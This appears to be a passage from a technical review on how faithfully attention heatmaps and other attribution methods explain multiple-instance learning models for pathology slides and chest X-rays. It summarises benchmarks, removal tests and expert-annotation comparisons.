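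Early and colleagues graded each ranking for a class by giving every instance near the top 1 point if it supported the class, −1 if it counted against the class and 0 if it was neutral. Earlier positions counted more, and a perfect ranking scored 1. For the attention model, ranking instances by attention weight scored 0.750 on average over the four classes. Ranking by single-instance scores reached 0.778, by leave-one-out scores 0.809, by the mean of those two scores 0.816, and by MILLI 0.917. MILLI had an advantage because Early and colleagues tuned two settings for it on each dataset.

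They also removed instances in order of importance and measured how much faster the output fell than with random orders. Attention scored only 0.002, against 0.181 for MILLI, almost entirely because of how they averaged the scores. The probabilities of the four classes sum to 1, so whatever one class loses when an instance is removed, the other classes gain. Attention gives the same order of removal for every class, so the changes average to zero over the four classes, as they would even if that order ranked instances perfectly by influence. The score confirms that one map cannot explain four classes at once, but it doesn't measure how well attention finds influential instances.

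Attention also ranked instances less well than single-instance scores did on colon tissue images from the dataset that Ilse and colleagues used, with a ranking score of 0.692 against 0.847. These figures are averaged over the positive and negative classes, so some of the gap again arises because attention weights have no sign.

*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to three tasks with bags of 30 digits. 4-Bags has the same rule as 4-MNIST-Bags. In Pos-Neg, the digits 4, 6 and 8 are positive and 5, 7 and 9 are negative, and a bag belongs to class 1 if it contains more distinct positive digits than distinct negative ones. In Adjacent Pairs, a bag belongs to class 1 if it contains two consecutive digits from 0 to 4, such as a 2 and a 3.

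For each class, Hense and colleagues labelled every digit as supporting, opposing or irrelevant. They measured how well an explanation ranked the supporting digits at the top and the opposing ones at the bottom, and averaged the two results. A perfect explanation scores 1. The score for random rankings depends on how many digits count as evidence, so it differs between tasks. The table gives the results for ABMIL, averaged over 30 training runs.

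| | 4-Bags | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for classifying bags | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Random ranking | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention weights | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Single-instance score | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Integrated gradients add up a model's gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, they can give an instance a negative score.

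On 4-Bags, the model classified the bags perfectly, but its attention scored only 0.53. On Pos-Neg, attention was barely better than a random ranking, because opposing evidence tends to get high attention, which places it at the top of the ranking instead of the bottom. The results were similar for TransMIL, a transformer for bags. Hense and colleagues combined its attention by rollout, which scored 0.52 on 4-Bags and 0.46 on Pos-Neg.

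This measure requires information that attention weights cannot express, so a low score does not mean that the weights were random. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) reran 4-Bags in *CAR-MIL*. ABMIL's attention scored 0.868 for finding the supporting digits alone and 0.531 when opposing evidence also counted. On this task, attention identifies the digits that support the label fairly well but is poor at identifying those that oppose it. This may be a minor weakness in a tumour detector that only needs to find signs of cancer. It matters more for predicting survival, where a strong immune response and an aggressive tumour pattern on the same slide support opposite conclusions, as Hense and colleagues point out.

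The single-instance score did much better than attention on the first two tasks but fell to 0.73 on Adjacent Pairs. In that task, a 4 supports class 1 only if the bag also contains a 3 and is otherwise irrelevant, but an image's single-instance score is the same in every bag. The score worked best on Pos-Neg, where each digit always has the same meaning.

Leave-one-out scores take the rest of the bag into account, but redundancy would limit them here. Hense and colleagues drew each bag's 30 images from about five different digits, so each of those digits appears roughly six times. Removing a single 3 would usually leave several others to pair with the 4, so the prediction would hardly change.

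Even relevance propagation reached only 0.77 on Adjacent Pairs, where random rankings score 0.54. Some of that shortfall may come from the model, which had an AUC of 0.88 and so had not fully learned the rule. A faithful explanation of such a model will not match the correct evidence labels perfectly.

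## Removing patches from pathology slides

Removal tests check a ranking of patches only against the model's own output, so researchers can run them on real slides, where the decisive patches are unknown.

### How patch flipping works

Patch flipping tests patch scores by removing patches from a slide in order of score. The tester ranks the patches, divides the ranking into 100 equal groups, and removes the groups one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. After each removal, the model makes a new prediction from the remaining patches. The tester then restores the slide and repeats the process, starting with the lowest-scoring group. If the ranking is good, the model's output falls early in the first run and late, if at all, in the second.

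Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, combine the two curves into one number. If $X_m$ is the slide after $m$ steps and $F$ is the model's output, the area under a curve is

$$P = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} F(X_m),$$

and the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the area between the curves:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = P_{\text{bottom first}} - P_{\text{top first}} .$$

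A higher SRG is better. A random ranking has an expected SRG of zero, because every order is as likely as its reverse.

The bag of four instances from the algebra above makes a small example. Its attention weights are 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and its single-instance scores are 2, 2, −4 and 6. With so few instances, each group contains one, and the sums are divided by 4. The table shows the output after each step, assuming the model returns 0 for an empty bag.

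| Instances removed | Attention, top first | Attention, bottom first | Single-instance score, top first | Single-instance score, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.24 |
| 2 | −1.50 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 2.00 | −4.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area | 1.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 3.0 |

The single-instance score has an SRG of 3.3, while attention has −0.1, about what a random order would get. Attention ranks instance 3, which counts against the positive class, above instance 4, which strongly supports it. Removing instances from the top of the ranking therefore leaves instance 4 alone at the end, and the output jumps to 6.

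### Relevance propagation and integrated gradients

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer, so the total stays the same. A patch's score is the sum of its features' shares. The version for MIL treats the attention weights as constants. In an ABMIL model with a linear classifier and no constant term, each instance therefore receives $a_m s_m$. For the four instances this gives 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.3, the same values as the zeroing effects.

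Integrated gradients scales every feature of every patch in a slide proportionally from zero to its real value. The method averages each feature's gradient along this path, multiplies the average by the feature's real value, and adds up the results for each patch. The attention weights start out equal because all the patches are identical at zero, and they change along the path. Integrated gradients therefore includes a patch's effect on the attention weights, which relevance propagation leaves out.

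Ranking the four instances by relevance gives an SRG of 2.7, compared with 3.3 for the single-instance score. Relevance does better when removal starts from the top, with an area of −0.8 against −0.3, but the single-instance score has the higher SRG because it does better when removal starts from the bottom. A study that removes patches only from the top can therefore favour a different method from one that uses both directions.

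### Removal from the top on four datasets

Hense and colleagues removed patches only from the top. Besides their digit tasks, they tested four kinds of prediction on real slides:

- whether a lymph node contains breast cancer, using CAMELYON16, a public set of 400 slides of which 160 contain tumour
- which of two subtypes a lung cancer belongs to
- whether a head and neck cancer carries human papillomavirus (HPV), which was true of 43 of the 433 slides
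- whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the gene TP53

The slides averaged about 10,000 patches each. The pretrained network CTransPath encoded the patches, and either ABMIL or the transformer TransMIL combined the encodings. Hense and colleagues scored only the slides that the model had classified correctly, as Chraki and colleagues later did for CAR-MIL. The table gives the mean area under the removal curve, where lower is better.

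| Model | Task | Random order | Attention | Single-instance score | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | Lymph node tumour | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| ABMIL | Lung subtype | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| ABMIL | HPV | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ABMIL | TP53 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| TransMIL | Lymph node tumour | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
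| TransMIL | Lung subtype | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| TransMIL | HPV | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| TransMIL | TP53 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

Random removal hardly changes the prediction because the remaining patches are still a fair sample of the slide. Attention did better than random removal in every row, although its advantage for HPV was not statistically significant. Relevance propagation was best throughout. On lung subtypes with ABMIL, for example, its area was 0.25, against 0.70 for attention and 0.98 for random order.

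Attention probably did better at finding lymph node tumours than its mean area of 0.65 suggests. The standard deviation across slides was 0.46, close to the highest possible for that mean, so most slides must have had an area near 0 or near 1. About three-fifths of the test slides are tumour-free, and a model will usually still classify such a slide as tumour-free whichever patches are removed. The slides near 0 were therefore probably the ones with tumour, where removing the highest-attention patches quickly reversed the prediction.

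The same reasoning may explain the weak result for HPV. Nine-tenths of those slides are negative, and a negative prediction may rest on the absence of signs of the virus, as with the negative diabetes notes. But relevance propagation lowered the area to 0.71 with ABMIL, so the slides did contain influential patches that a better ranking could identify.

The HPV task also shows a weakness of the single-instance score. For one slide, TransMIL gave a probability of HPV close to 0, but when it received the slide's patches one at a time, it scored each one between 0.95 and 0.97. The model evidently responded differently to a bag of one patch than to a whole slide.

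### Sixty settings

The 2026 study by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues is much broader. It comes from largely the same team, which had also adapted relevance propagation to MIL. The researchers kept the four classification tasks and added two regression tasks on breast cancer slides, predicting the activity of the gene AURKA and a score for defects in DNA repair. They also predicted survival for patients with breast, kidney, brain and colorectal cancer.

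For each of these ten datasets, they used two newer patch encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, and three architectures: ABMIL, a transformer, and MambaMIL, which reads the patches as a sequence before applying attention pooling. In each of the resulting 60 settings, they computed the SRG of six methods and a random order for every test slide, including slides the model got wrong.

They then ranked the six methods and random order on each slide from 1 (best) to 7. Averaged over all settings, the single-instance score had a mean rank of 1.8, relevance propagation 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention, squared gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. If these three and random order had always filled the last four places by chance, each would have averaged 5.5. Comparing the sizes of the differences produced the same two groups, with attention in the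 same group as random order.

The best method depended mainly on the architecture and the type of task. The single-instance score was best for ABMIL and MambaMIL, and relevance propagation was best for transformers, which mix information from different patches. For example, when an ABMIL model predicted the DNA repair score, the single-instance score had a mean rank of 1.5 and relevance propagation 2.1. When a transformer predicted survival with kidney cancer, relevance propagation had a mean rank of 1.4 and the single-instance score 2.3. In both cases, attention was no better than removing patches in random order on many slides.

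Attention was more competitive in classification. In two CAMELYON16 settings, one with ABMIL and one with MambaMIL, it did not differ significantly from integrated gradients. In the other 58 settings, each of the three leading methods differed significantly from attention.

Some of the models predicted poorly. For TP53 mutations, the average AUC was between 0.62 and 0.71, depending on the encoder and architecture, so even a faithful heatmap might show little about the mutation.

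Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues list several limitations. All six methods give each patch a single score, so none can show that two patches matter only in combination. SRG tests the order of the scores but not whether their size matches the size of the effect, for example in units of survival risk. The study did not test other desirable properties, such as whether the heatmap stays stable when the slide changes slightly. It also left out models designed to be interpretable, such as additive MIL, which computes its output as a sum of patch scores. The researchers recommend comparing several methods for each new application instead of relying on the overall ranking.

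### Why only one study found attention better than random order

The two studies differ in their measure, tasks, slides and encoders, but the difference in tasks probably matters most. In regression and survival prediction, the output can be high or low, and a ranking gets a good SRG score only if its top patches push the output up. On a low-risk slide, the most influential patches may be those that lower the predicted risk. If attention ranks them first, removing them raises the output and the SRG is negative.

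This reversal can be complete, as a bag from the earlier algebra shows. The bag has two key instances with scores of 3 and weights of 0.30 and 0.20, and five background instances with scores of 0 and weights of 0.10. Attention ranks the key instances first and has an SRG of 1.9. If the key instances score −3 instead, the weights and ranking stay the same, but the SRG is −1.9. Across patients with both kinds of slide, the average SRG could be near zero even if attention ranked the influential patches first every time. Like attention weights, squared gradients have no sign, and they ended up in the same group as attention.

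The low ranks show that a reader can't use attention to find the patches that raise a predicted risk, but they do not prove that attention picks influential patches no better than chance. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues note that it is unclear how areas with high attention relate to the predicted survival risk.

Adding the run from the bottom matters less in classification. With ABMIL on lung subtypes, attention had an area of 0.70 in the run from the top, so its SRG would have been positive unless the area in the run from the bottom was also as low as 0.70. The run from the bottom may matter more for ranking the leading methods. For ABMIL, relevance propagation beat the single-instance score in all four tasks of the 2024 study, but the single-instance score was best in 2026. The four-instance example shows the same reversal.

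The choice of slides probably put attention at a disadvantage in the later study. Slides that a model gets wrong are more likely to contain evidence for both classes, which attention cannot separate. The effect of the encoders is harder to judge. UNI2 and Virchow2 gave similar rankings, but the later study did not include CTransPath. With the newer encoders, ABMIL reached an AUC of 1.00 on CAMELYON16, up from 0.93. If better features make the slides easy to classify, training may constrain the attention weights less. Because these factors all changed together, we can't tell from the published results how much each contributed.

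Integrated gradients also changed rank, from no better than random order for three of the four transformer models in 2024 to among the three best methods for transformers in 2026. The later transformers may differ in design from the original TransMIL, so a finding about a method may not hold even for other models of the same general type.

### Adding and removing whole regions

Patch flipping gives one number per heatmap. To answer a specific question, such as whether a model needs the tumour at all, a researcher can instead remove or add a chosen region. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of such tests, called HIPPO, and applies them mainly to ABMIL models.

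In one experiment, the researchers deliberately introduced a shortcut by adding a blue square to every tumour-free slide in CAMELYON16, imitating a pathologist's marker pen. A new model trained on this data classified the test slides perfectly, and its attention maps highlighted the tumours. Yet removing the tumours did not change the predictions, because the model had learned to classify a slide as positive if it had no blue square.

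A heatmap of a positive slide could not have shown this shortcut, because the slide had no blue to highlight. A heatmap of a tumour-free slide might have revealed the blue square. HIPPO's search for influential patches also failed to locate the shortcut on the positive slides, but it found only tiny effects spread over the whole slide, which was enough to show that the tumour was not the reason for the prediction.

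Attention was more useful in a second case. A model had missed a metastasis, and its attention was concentrated on fatty tissue, which suggested that the fat had caused the error. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues confirmed this by removing the fat, after which the model classified the slide correctly. They then added the same fat to slides that models using five different encoders had correctly classified as positive. This caused between 1 and 5 new errors per model, out of 30 to 48 slides.

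The results were worse for models that predict survival. The researchers removed the 1 per cent of patches with the highest attention from slides that a model had rated as high-risk. In 40 per cent of 256 breast cancer slides and 45 per cent of 67 melanoma slides, those patches had been lowering the predicted risk. In those slides, a doctor who took the high-attention regions as the reason for the poor prognosis would have been wrong.

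On slides with a low predicted risk, the patches with the most attention raised the predicted risk in only 8 to 10 per cent of cases. Attention on these slides therefore fell mostly on evidence for low risk, which is when SRG turns negative. However, the melanoma model was barely better than chance, putting pairs of patients in the right order of survival 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for the breast cancer model.

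Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also studied brain tumours in which ABMIL models had missed a mutation in the gene IDH. Removing the 20 per cent of patches with the most attention corrected 16 per cent of these errors. Removing the same number of patches selected by HIPPO's search corrected 76 per cent, even though the two selections typically shared 70 per cent of their patches. In a transformer, removing the patches selected by attention rollout corrected 27 per cent of errors, compared with 82 per cent for HIPPO's search.

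Adding tissue can expose errors that don't show up in accuracy figures. An ABMIL model with the UNI encoder classified every CAMELYON16 test slide correctly. But when researchers added a single 128-micrometre-wide tumour patch to each of 80 tumour-free slides, the model failed to detect it in 33.

### Whether removal tests are fair

The IDH comparison is partly circular. HIPPO's search selects patches because removing them moves the output in the desired direction, and the researchers then judged the selection by removing those patches. Attention weights are not chosen for this effect, so the search was almost certain to do better. The 16 per cent figure for attention is more informative, because a user might well assume that the patches with the highest attention had caused the error.

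The benchmark by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues may have a milder form of the same bias, because a single-instance score resembles the last steps of a removal curve, when few patches are left. But relevance propagation and integrated gradients do not remove any patches, and they scored nearly as well. Relevance propagation beat the single-instance score on transformers. Testing removal scores by removal therefore does not fully explain the gap between these methods and attention.

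A small experiment in the same paper supports this without removing patches. It used four breast cancer slides on which other researchers had measured gene activity at many points. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues cut the slides into regions of up to 10 by 10 patches and trained a transformer to predict the total activity of a gene in each region. They checked whether the scores of individual patches matched the local measurements, which the model had never received.

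For the gene FASN, the single-instance score and integrated gradients correlated with the measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three slides and moderately on the fourth. Relevance propagation did equally well on those three slides but failed on the fourth. For the gene ERBB2, the three methods' correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention had lower correlations for both genes. The experiment favours scores that treat patches separately, because the target is a sum over patches. The researchers also chose genes that their model could predict.

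Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that a slide is still a realistic input after it has lost its most important patches. Their training procedure supports this as far as the number of patches is concerned. They trained on random samples of 2,048 patches per slide, and a slide with 10,000 patches still has about 100 left at the last step before it is empty.

Removing all the tumour changes the composition of the bag in a way that random sampling does not, because a random sample of a tumour slide still contains tumour. A lymph node slide without its tumour resembles a healthy lymph node, but a head and neck cancer slide without its tumour resembles nothing in the training data, where every slide shows a cancer. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* describes a HIPPO test with the same problem, in which all the tissue inside pathologists' pen marks was removed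 from breast cancer slides. If the predicted risk falls in such a test, the tumour may have been necessary for the original prediction, or the model may be responding unpredictably to a kind of slide that was absent from its training data. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues acknowledge that their altered slides may not always be biologically plausible.

Even in lymph nodes, removing the tumour may not remove every sign of it. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed the annotated tumour from 22 slides with large metastases, and the model with the UNI encoder still classified 9 of them as positive. When they also removed a margin of about a millimetre around the tumour, only 3 were still positive. The model may have learned that tissue near a tumour looks different, or it may be poor at separating healthy from cancerous tissue. Stray tumour cells outside the annotators' outlines could explain some of the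 errors, but probably not all. When the researchers took millimetre-wide bands of tissue that began a quarter of a millimetre outside the outlines and added them to healthy slides, 7 of the 49 bands led on average to a positive prediction.

The end point of the curve has no natural meaning, because a model cannot average an empty bag. Both teams that used patch flipping gave the model an array of zeros instead. Its output for this array depends on constants learned in training, so it could favour either class. This does not affect SRG, because the value appears in both curves and cancels. In a test that removes patches only in order from the highest score down, the value adds the same amount to every method's area for a given slide, so it cannot change the methods' ranking. Zeros matter more for integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the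 real slide and for a slide of zeros. If the output for zeros already favours cancer, the scores explain only why the real slide's output is higher or lower than that.

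## Comparing attention with expert annotations

More often than they use removal, researchers check a heatmap by comparing it with regions a specialist has marked. A close match shows the map is plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on what the specialist marked.

### Tumour outlines in lymph nodes

Plausibility and faithfulness should agree most closely on CAMELYON16. Pathologists outlined the tumour on these slides, and a slide is positive only if it contains tumour, so an accurate model is likely to use the outlined tissue.

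Chraki and colleagues trained several MIL models on CAMELYON16 and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each model's attention identified tumour patches. Precision is the percentage of highlighted patches that contain tumour, and recall is the percentage of tumour patches that are highlighted. The curve plots precision against recall as the attention cut-off for highlighting is lowered. A perfect ranking scores 100, while a random one scores about the percentage of patches that contain tumour, which is small on most of these slides. The table gives averages over three training runs.

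| Model | AUC for classifying slides | Precision-recall area for finding tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.5 | – |
| ABMIL | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| CLAM | 99.7 | 94.4 |
| DSMIL | 98.9 | 80.6 |
| TransMIL | 99.9 | 28.2 |

The plain mean did badly, so this task needs a model that picks out a few patches. The synthetic MIL bags of Haab and colleagues probably did not need such a model, which may explain why ABMIL's attention was much more dependable here. DSMIL, which weights patches by their similarity to the highest-scoring one, was less consistent. Its tumour-finding score had a standard deviation of 11.2 across the three runs, although its slide AUC varied by only about 1.

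TransMIL was the best classifier in the table, but its map was the least accurate at locating tumour. The map came from attention rollout, which ignores the size and direction of value vectors. To classify so well, the model must have used information from the tumour. When Hense and colleagues tested a TransMIL model on the same task, relevance propagation identified influential patches much better than attention did. The score of 28.2 is therefore more likely to reflect the weakness of attention rollout than a failure to detect the tumour.

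Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, compared ABMIL's attention with methods that treat the model as a black box. Their own search method replaces large blocks of the slide with a blurred version, which usually removes the patches in those blocks from the bag, and records how far the tumour score falls. It then splits each of the blocks with the largest effects into four and repeats the process, down to single patches.

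The tests used ten tumour slides. Localisation is the probability that a tumour patch ranks above a nearby patch without tumour. The deletion score is the model's average tumour probability after the top-ranked 0.1 to 10 per cent of patches are removed, so lower is better. It covers only the nine slides that the model had classified as tumour.

| Method | Localisation AUC | Tumour probability after deletion | Typical number of model runs |
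|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.995 | 0.279 | 1 |
| Search | 0.939 | 0.562 | 200 |
| Occlusion of large blocks | 0.696 | 0.717 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.561 | 0.539 | 18,299 |

Attention performed best on both tests with the least computation, but it had an advantage over the other methods because it had access to the model's internal calculations. Although the patch ranked highest by leave-one-out was tumour on every slide, the method's scores were close to chance at localisation, probably because of redundancy. Danese and colleagues showed the same weakness in artificial images with two or four copies of a target, where their search and three other removal methods recovered only 29 to 70 per cent of the copies.

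ABMIL's attention scored lower in *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026), with an average AUC of 0.717 over 49 CAMELYON16 tumour slides after a single training run. Some of the gap may come from the choice of slides, encoder and comparison tissue, and some from the variation between runs that Haab and colleagues found. Studies also define a tumour patch differently. Danese and colleagues required tumour to fill at least half the patch, while *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) sets the minimum at 1 per cent.

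Success on CAMELYON16 does not carry over to every kind of slide either. BRACS is a collection of breast tissue slides that a model must sort into seven classes, from normal to invasive cancer. *SGPMIL* (2025) reports that on BRACS the attention of ABMIL and CLAM was no better than chance at finding the annotated regions. These slides are also hard to classify. In the comparison by Chraki and colleagues, ABMIL's accuracy on them, averaged over the classes, was 38.2 per cent.

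A map can also match the outlines without any connection to the classifier. *One Prior, Every Encoder* (2026) describes a model that learns which regions of a slide to weight without any labels for the task. In every dataset, its maps located lesions better than the attention of ABMIL models trained on the task, except on CAMELYON16 with encoders not used in its training, where its AUC was 0.002 lower. These maps cannot explain an ABMIL model's prediction, because they come from a different model. If they match the outlines as well as ABMIL's own attention does, such a match is weak evidence of what ABMIL used.

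### Why good localisation can go with a poor removal curve

The two kinds of test clearly disagree in one of Danese and colleagues' results. Their search located tumour far better than leave-one-out scores did (0.939 against 0.561), but deleting its top patches lowered the tumour probability slightly less than deleting the top leave-one-out patches. Localisation depends on how all the tumour patches rank against other tissue, whereas the deletion test depends on whether the top tenth of the ranking includes the patches that most support the prediction.

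Attention can also rank every tumour patch above every healthy one but misorder the tumour patches by their contribution to the prediction. Suppose an ABMIL model with a linear classifier sees three tumour patches with attention weights of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 and prediction scores of 0.5, 1 and 6. Three healthy patches share the remaining 0.25, each with a weight below 0.20 and a score of −1. The output is 1.35, and the third tumour patch contributes the most to it (1.2) despite having the lowest attention of the three. A comparison with a pathologist's outline would still give this attention map a perfect score, because the outline only separates tumour from healthy tissue.

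Removing the patches in order of attention changes the output from 1.35 to 1.71, then 2.11, then −1. The model's confidence rises when the first two tumour patches are removed because their scores are below the bag's mean. Removing only the third patch would have lowered the output to 0.19. Chraki and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in ABMIL, whose confidence did not fall steadily when they removed instances from correctly classified bags in order of attention.

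The two results also come from different sets of slides. A slide must contain some tumour to get a localisation score, so these scores exclude healthy slides. Hense and colleagues included healthy slides in their patch-flipping results, and removing patches from a healthy slide seldom changes the prediction. Danese and colleagues deleted patches only from slides that their model had classified as tumour, which is one reason attention did so well in their test.

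Finally, a model can attend to tumour without depending on it, as in the blue-square experiment by Kaczmarzyk and colleagues.

### Highlighted patches on healthy slides

Expert outlines cannot be used to test the heatmap of a healthy slide, because the slide has nothing to outline and the heatmap still highlights some patches. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between attention scores, so lowering every score on a slide by 5 does not change the weights. The heatmap therefore cannot show that the scoring network gave every patch a low score.

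*DTFD-MIL*, which described these false highlights in 2022, also offered a remedy. It calculates a signal for each patch $k$ and class $c$ from the gradient of the model's output. With a linear classifier, the signal reduces to

$$L_k^c = a_k\, w_c^\top h_k ,$$

where $w_c$ holds the classifier's weights for class $c$. This is the attention weight times the patch's own prediction score, without the constant term. A second softmax, this time over the classes, turns the signals into a probability for each patch. On tumour-free slides, most of the regions that attention had highlighted then came out as negative. The evidence consisted of heatmaps of parts of five slides, from a model with a slide AUC of only 0.854. But the reasoning does not depend on that model, since a patch can have a high weight and still count against tumour.

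In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) tested whether a highlighted patch differs from normal tissue by more than chance would explain. They counted a patch as highlighted if its attention score before softmax was in the range of the top 5 per cent of patches from separate normal slides. Because this cut-off is fixed in advance, a healthy slide need not have any highlighted patches.

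For each highlighted patch, they found the three most similar patches in a reference set of 1,009 normal ones and took the most central of the three, $r$, for comparison. If $x$ and $r$ are the lists of 192 numbers that describe the two patches, and $\sigma$ is the typical variation among normal patches, the test statistic is

$$T = \frac{\lVert x - r\rVert}{\sqrt 2\,\sigma} .$$

An ordinary significance test would be invalid here because the data determine which patches it compares. Choosing a patch for its extreme attention score can make it look more unusual than it is, while choosing a similar reference makes the difference look smaller. Selective inference corrects for both choices. It calculates the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one, considering only random variations of the data that would have led to the same highlighted patch and reference. In simulations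 with no true difference, the corrected test gave false alarms about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. A test that ignored the selection gave far more false alarms when the researchers selected only patches with extremely high attention.

They then tested 30 normal and 9 tumour slides from one of the two CAMELYON16 hospitals, using only tumour slides with large metastases. Of the 297 highlighted patches on normal slides, 3.7 per cent differed significantly from their references, compared with 57.0 per cent of the 1,962 on tumour slides. Normal slides averaged about 10 highlighted patches and tumour slides 218, so the scores before softmax already separated the two groups, a difference that a rescaled heatmap would hide.

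The test can flag a high-attention patch that looks like ordinary tissue, as it did for one region on a tumour slide. The 43 per cent of patches that did not differ significantly from the reference may still be abnormal, because the test can miss real differences. A patch that did differ may not contain tumour, since a fold or a stain could also cause the difference. The test compares tissue only with other tissue, so it does not measure whether a patch affected the prediction. Testing low-attention patches from the same tumour slides would show how much of the 57 per cent is due to attention and how much to the size of the tumours.

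### Chest X-rays and models that answer questions

Tumour detection in lymph nodes suits attention well because each patch has one weight and the label depends on the tissue that the experts outlined. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested a harder case, in which vision-language models answer questions such as whether a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart.

They mainly tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, in its original form and after two kinds of fine-tuning meant to make it give the same answer when a question is reworded. One changed only layers 15 to 19, and the other changed all 34 layers. The researchers also tested LLaVA-RAD, built for radiology, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, and used two conventional X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, as controls. The classifiers' heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method.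 For the language models, the basic map was the attention from the last text token to the image tokens, averaged over heads and over layers 10 to 20.

The first test used 637 images from the PadChest collection on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. In the original MedGemma, the overlap score between the most-attended tenth of the image and the correct box was 0.037. Moving the box slightly raised the score to 0.042, and moving it to a random distant place raised the score to 0.052. Neither fine-tuning nor choosing different layers changed this pattern.

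The second test used 643 cases from CheXlocalize, where radiologists had marked findings pixel by pixel. No method put more than 22 per cent of a language model's heatmap inside the marked area. The DenseNet control did no better, with 20.9 per cent inside, compared with 21.4 per cent for the attention of a fine-tuned MedGemma. Findings often cover a small part of the film, so even a useful map can lie mostly outside the marked area. The brightest point of the fine-tuned model's map fell inside that area in 42.9 per cent of cases, against 37.5 per cent for DenseNet.

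A better baseline is the same map's score against shuffled masks. Both classifiers clearly beat it on every measure. MedGemma's attention also beat it, by 4 to 7 percentage points of heatmap mass, so it did track the marked findings in this dataset to some extent. Rollout scored no better with the real masks than with shuffled ones, and the brightest point of Qwen3-VL's map never fell on the finding.

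The third test compared the attention on each part of an image with the effect of covering that part. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid, covered the squares one at a time with grey, and recorded how far the model's margin in favour of its answer fell. They then calculated the rank correlation between these effects and the attention on each square. For Qwen3-VL, they used an 8 by 8 grid to save memory. The table gives the PadChest results, including the share of each map that lay inside the radiologists' boxes.

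| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion effects | Occlusion effects inside the box (%) | Attention inside the box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8 | 8.7 |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 tuned | −0.050 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1 | 19.8 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

For MedGemma, the occlusion maps agreed with the radiologists better than the attention maps did, so the model used the marked regions more than its attention indicated. Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern. A fifth of its attention was in the box, but covering the box's squares accounted for little of the total effect, so its attention map was more plausible than faithful.

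LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, +0.137, but it hardly used the images, giving the same answer without them in 99.1 per cent of cases. A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so tiny fluctuations in the margin count as much as large changes. The positive figure means only that attention tended to be slightly higher on squares whose removal changed the margin slightly more. Since removing these squares made almost no difference, a faithful map for this model would be nearly blank.

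The negative correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.098 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the ranks, and the confidence intervals exclude zero because the study covered hundreds of images. On 300 images from another collection, VinDr-CXR, the original MedGemma had a correlation of +0.061. Attention was a poor guide to the influential squares on both datasets, but the results do not show that models consistently attend to the wrong places.

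Ignoring the direction of the occlusion effects made MedGemma's correlation on PadChest more negative, at −0.263, so the result is not explained by attention weights having no sign. Integrated gradients did no better, at −0.276. RISE, which measures importance by hiding random parts of the image, had a correlation of about 0.01 because the models barely responded to its masks. RISE and occlusion both work by hiding parts of the image, so their disagreement suggests that some of the problem may lie in the occlusion map itself.

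One possible cause is the grey fill, since a model may react to a grey square on the black background of an X-ray even when the square covers nothing of interest. The researchers found no positive correlation with any of the other fills they tried, so the fill may affect the strength of the result but does not explain the lack of agreement. Another possible cause is redundancy, since an enlarged heart extends over many squares.

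The controls do not resolve this, because Sadanandan and Behzadan did not calculate the occlusion correlation for the two classifiers. Without that figure, it is unclear how high a good heatmap would score. They did test DenseNet by revealing an image step by step, starting with the areas its heatmap ranks highest. This order scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order, a statistically clear but small advantage.

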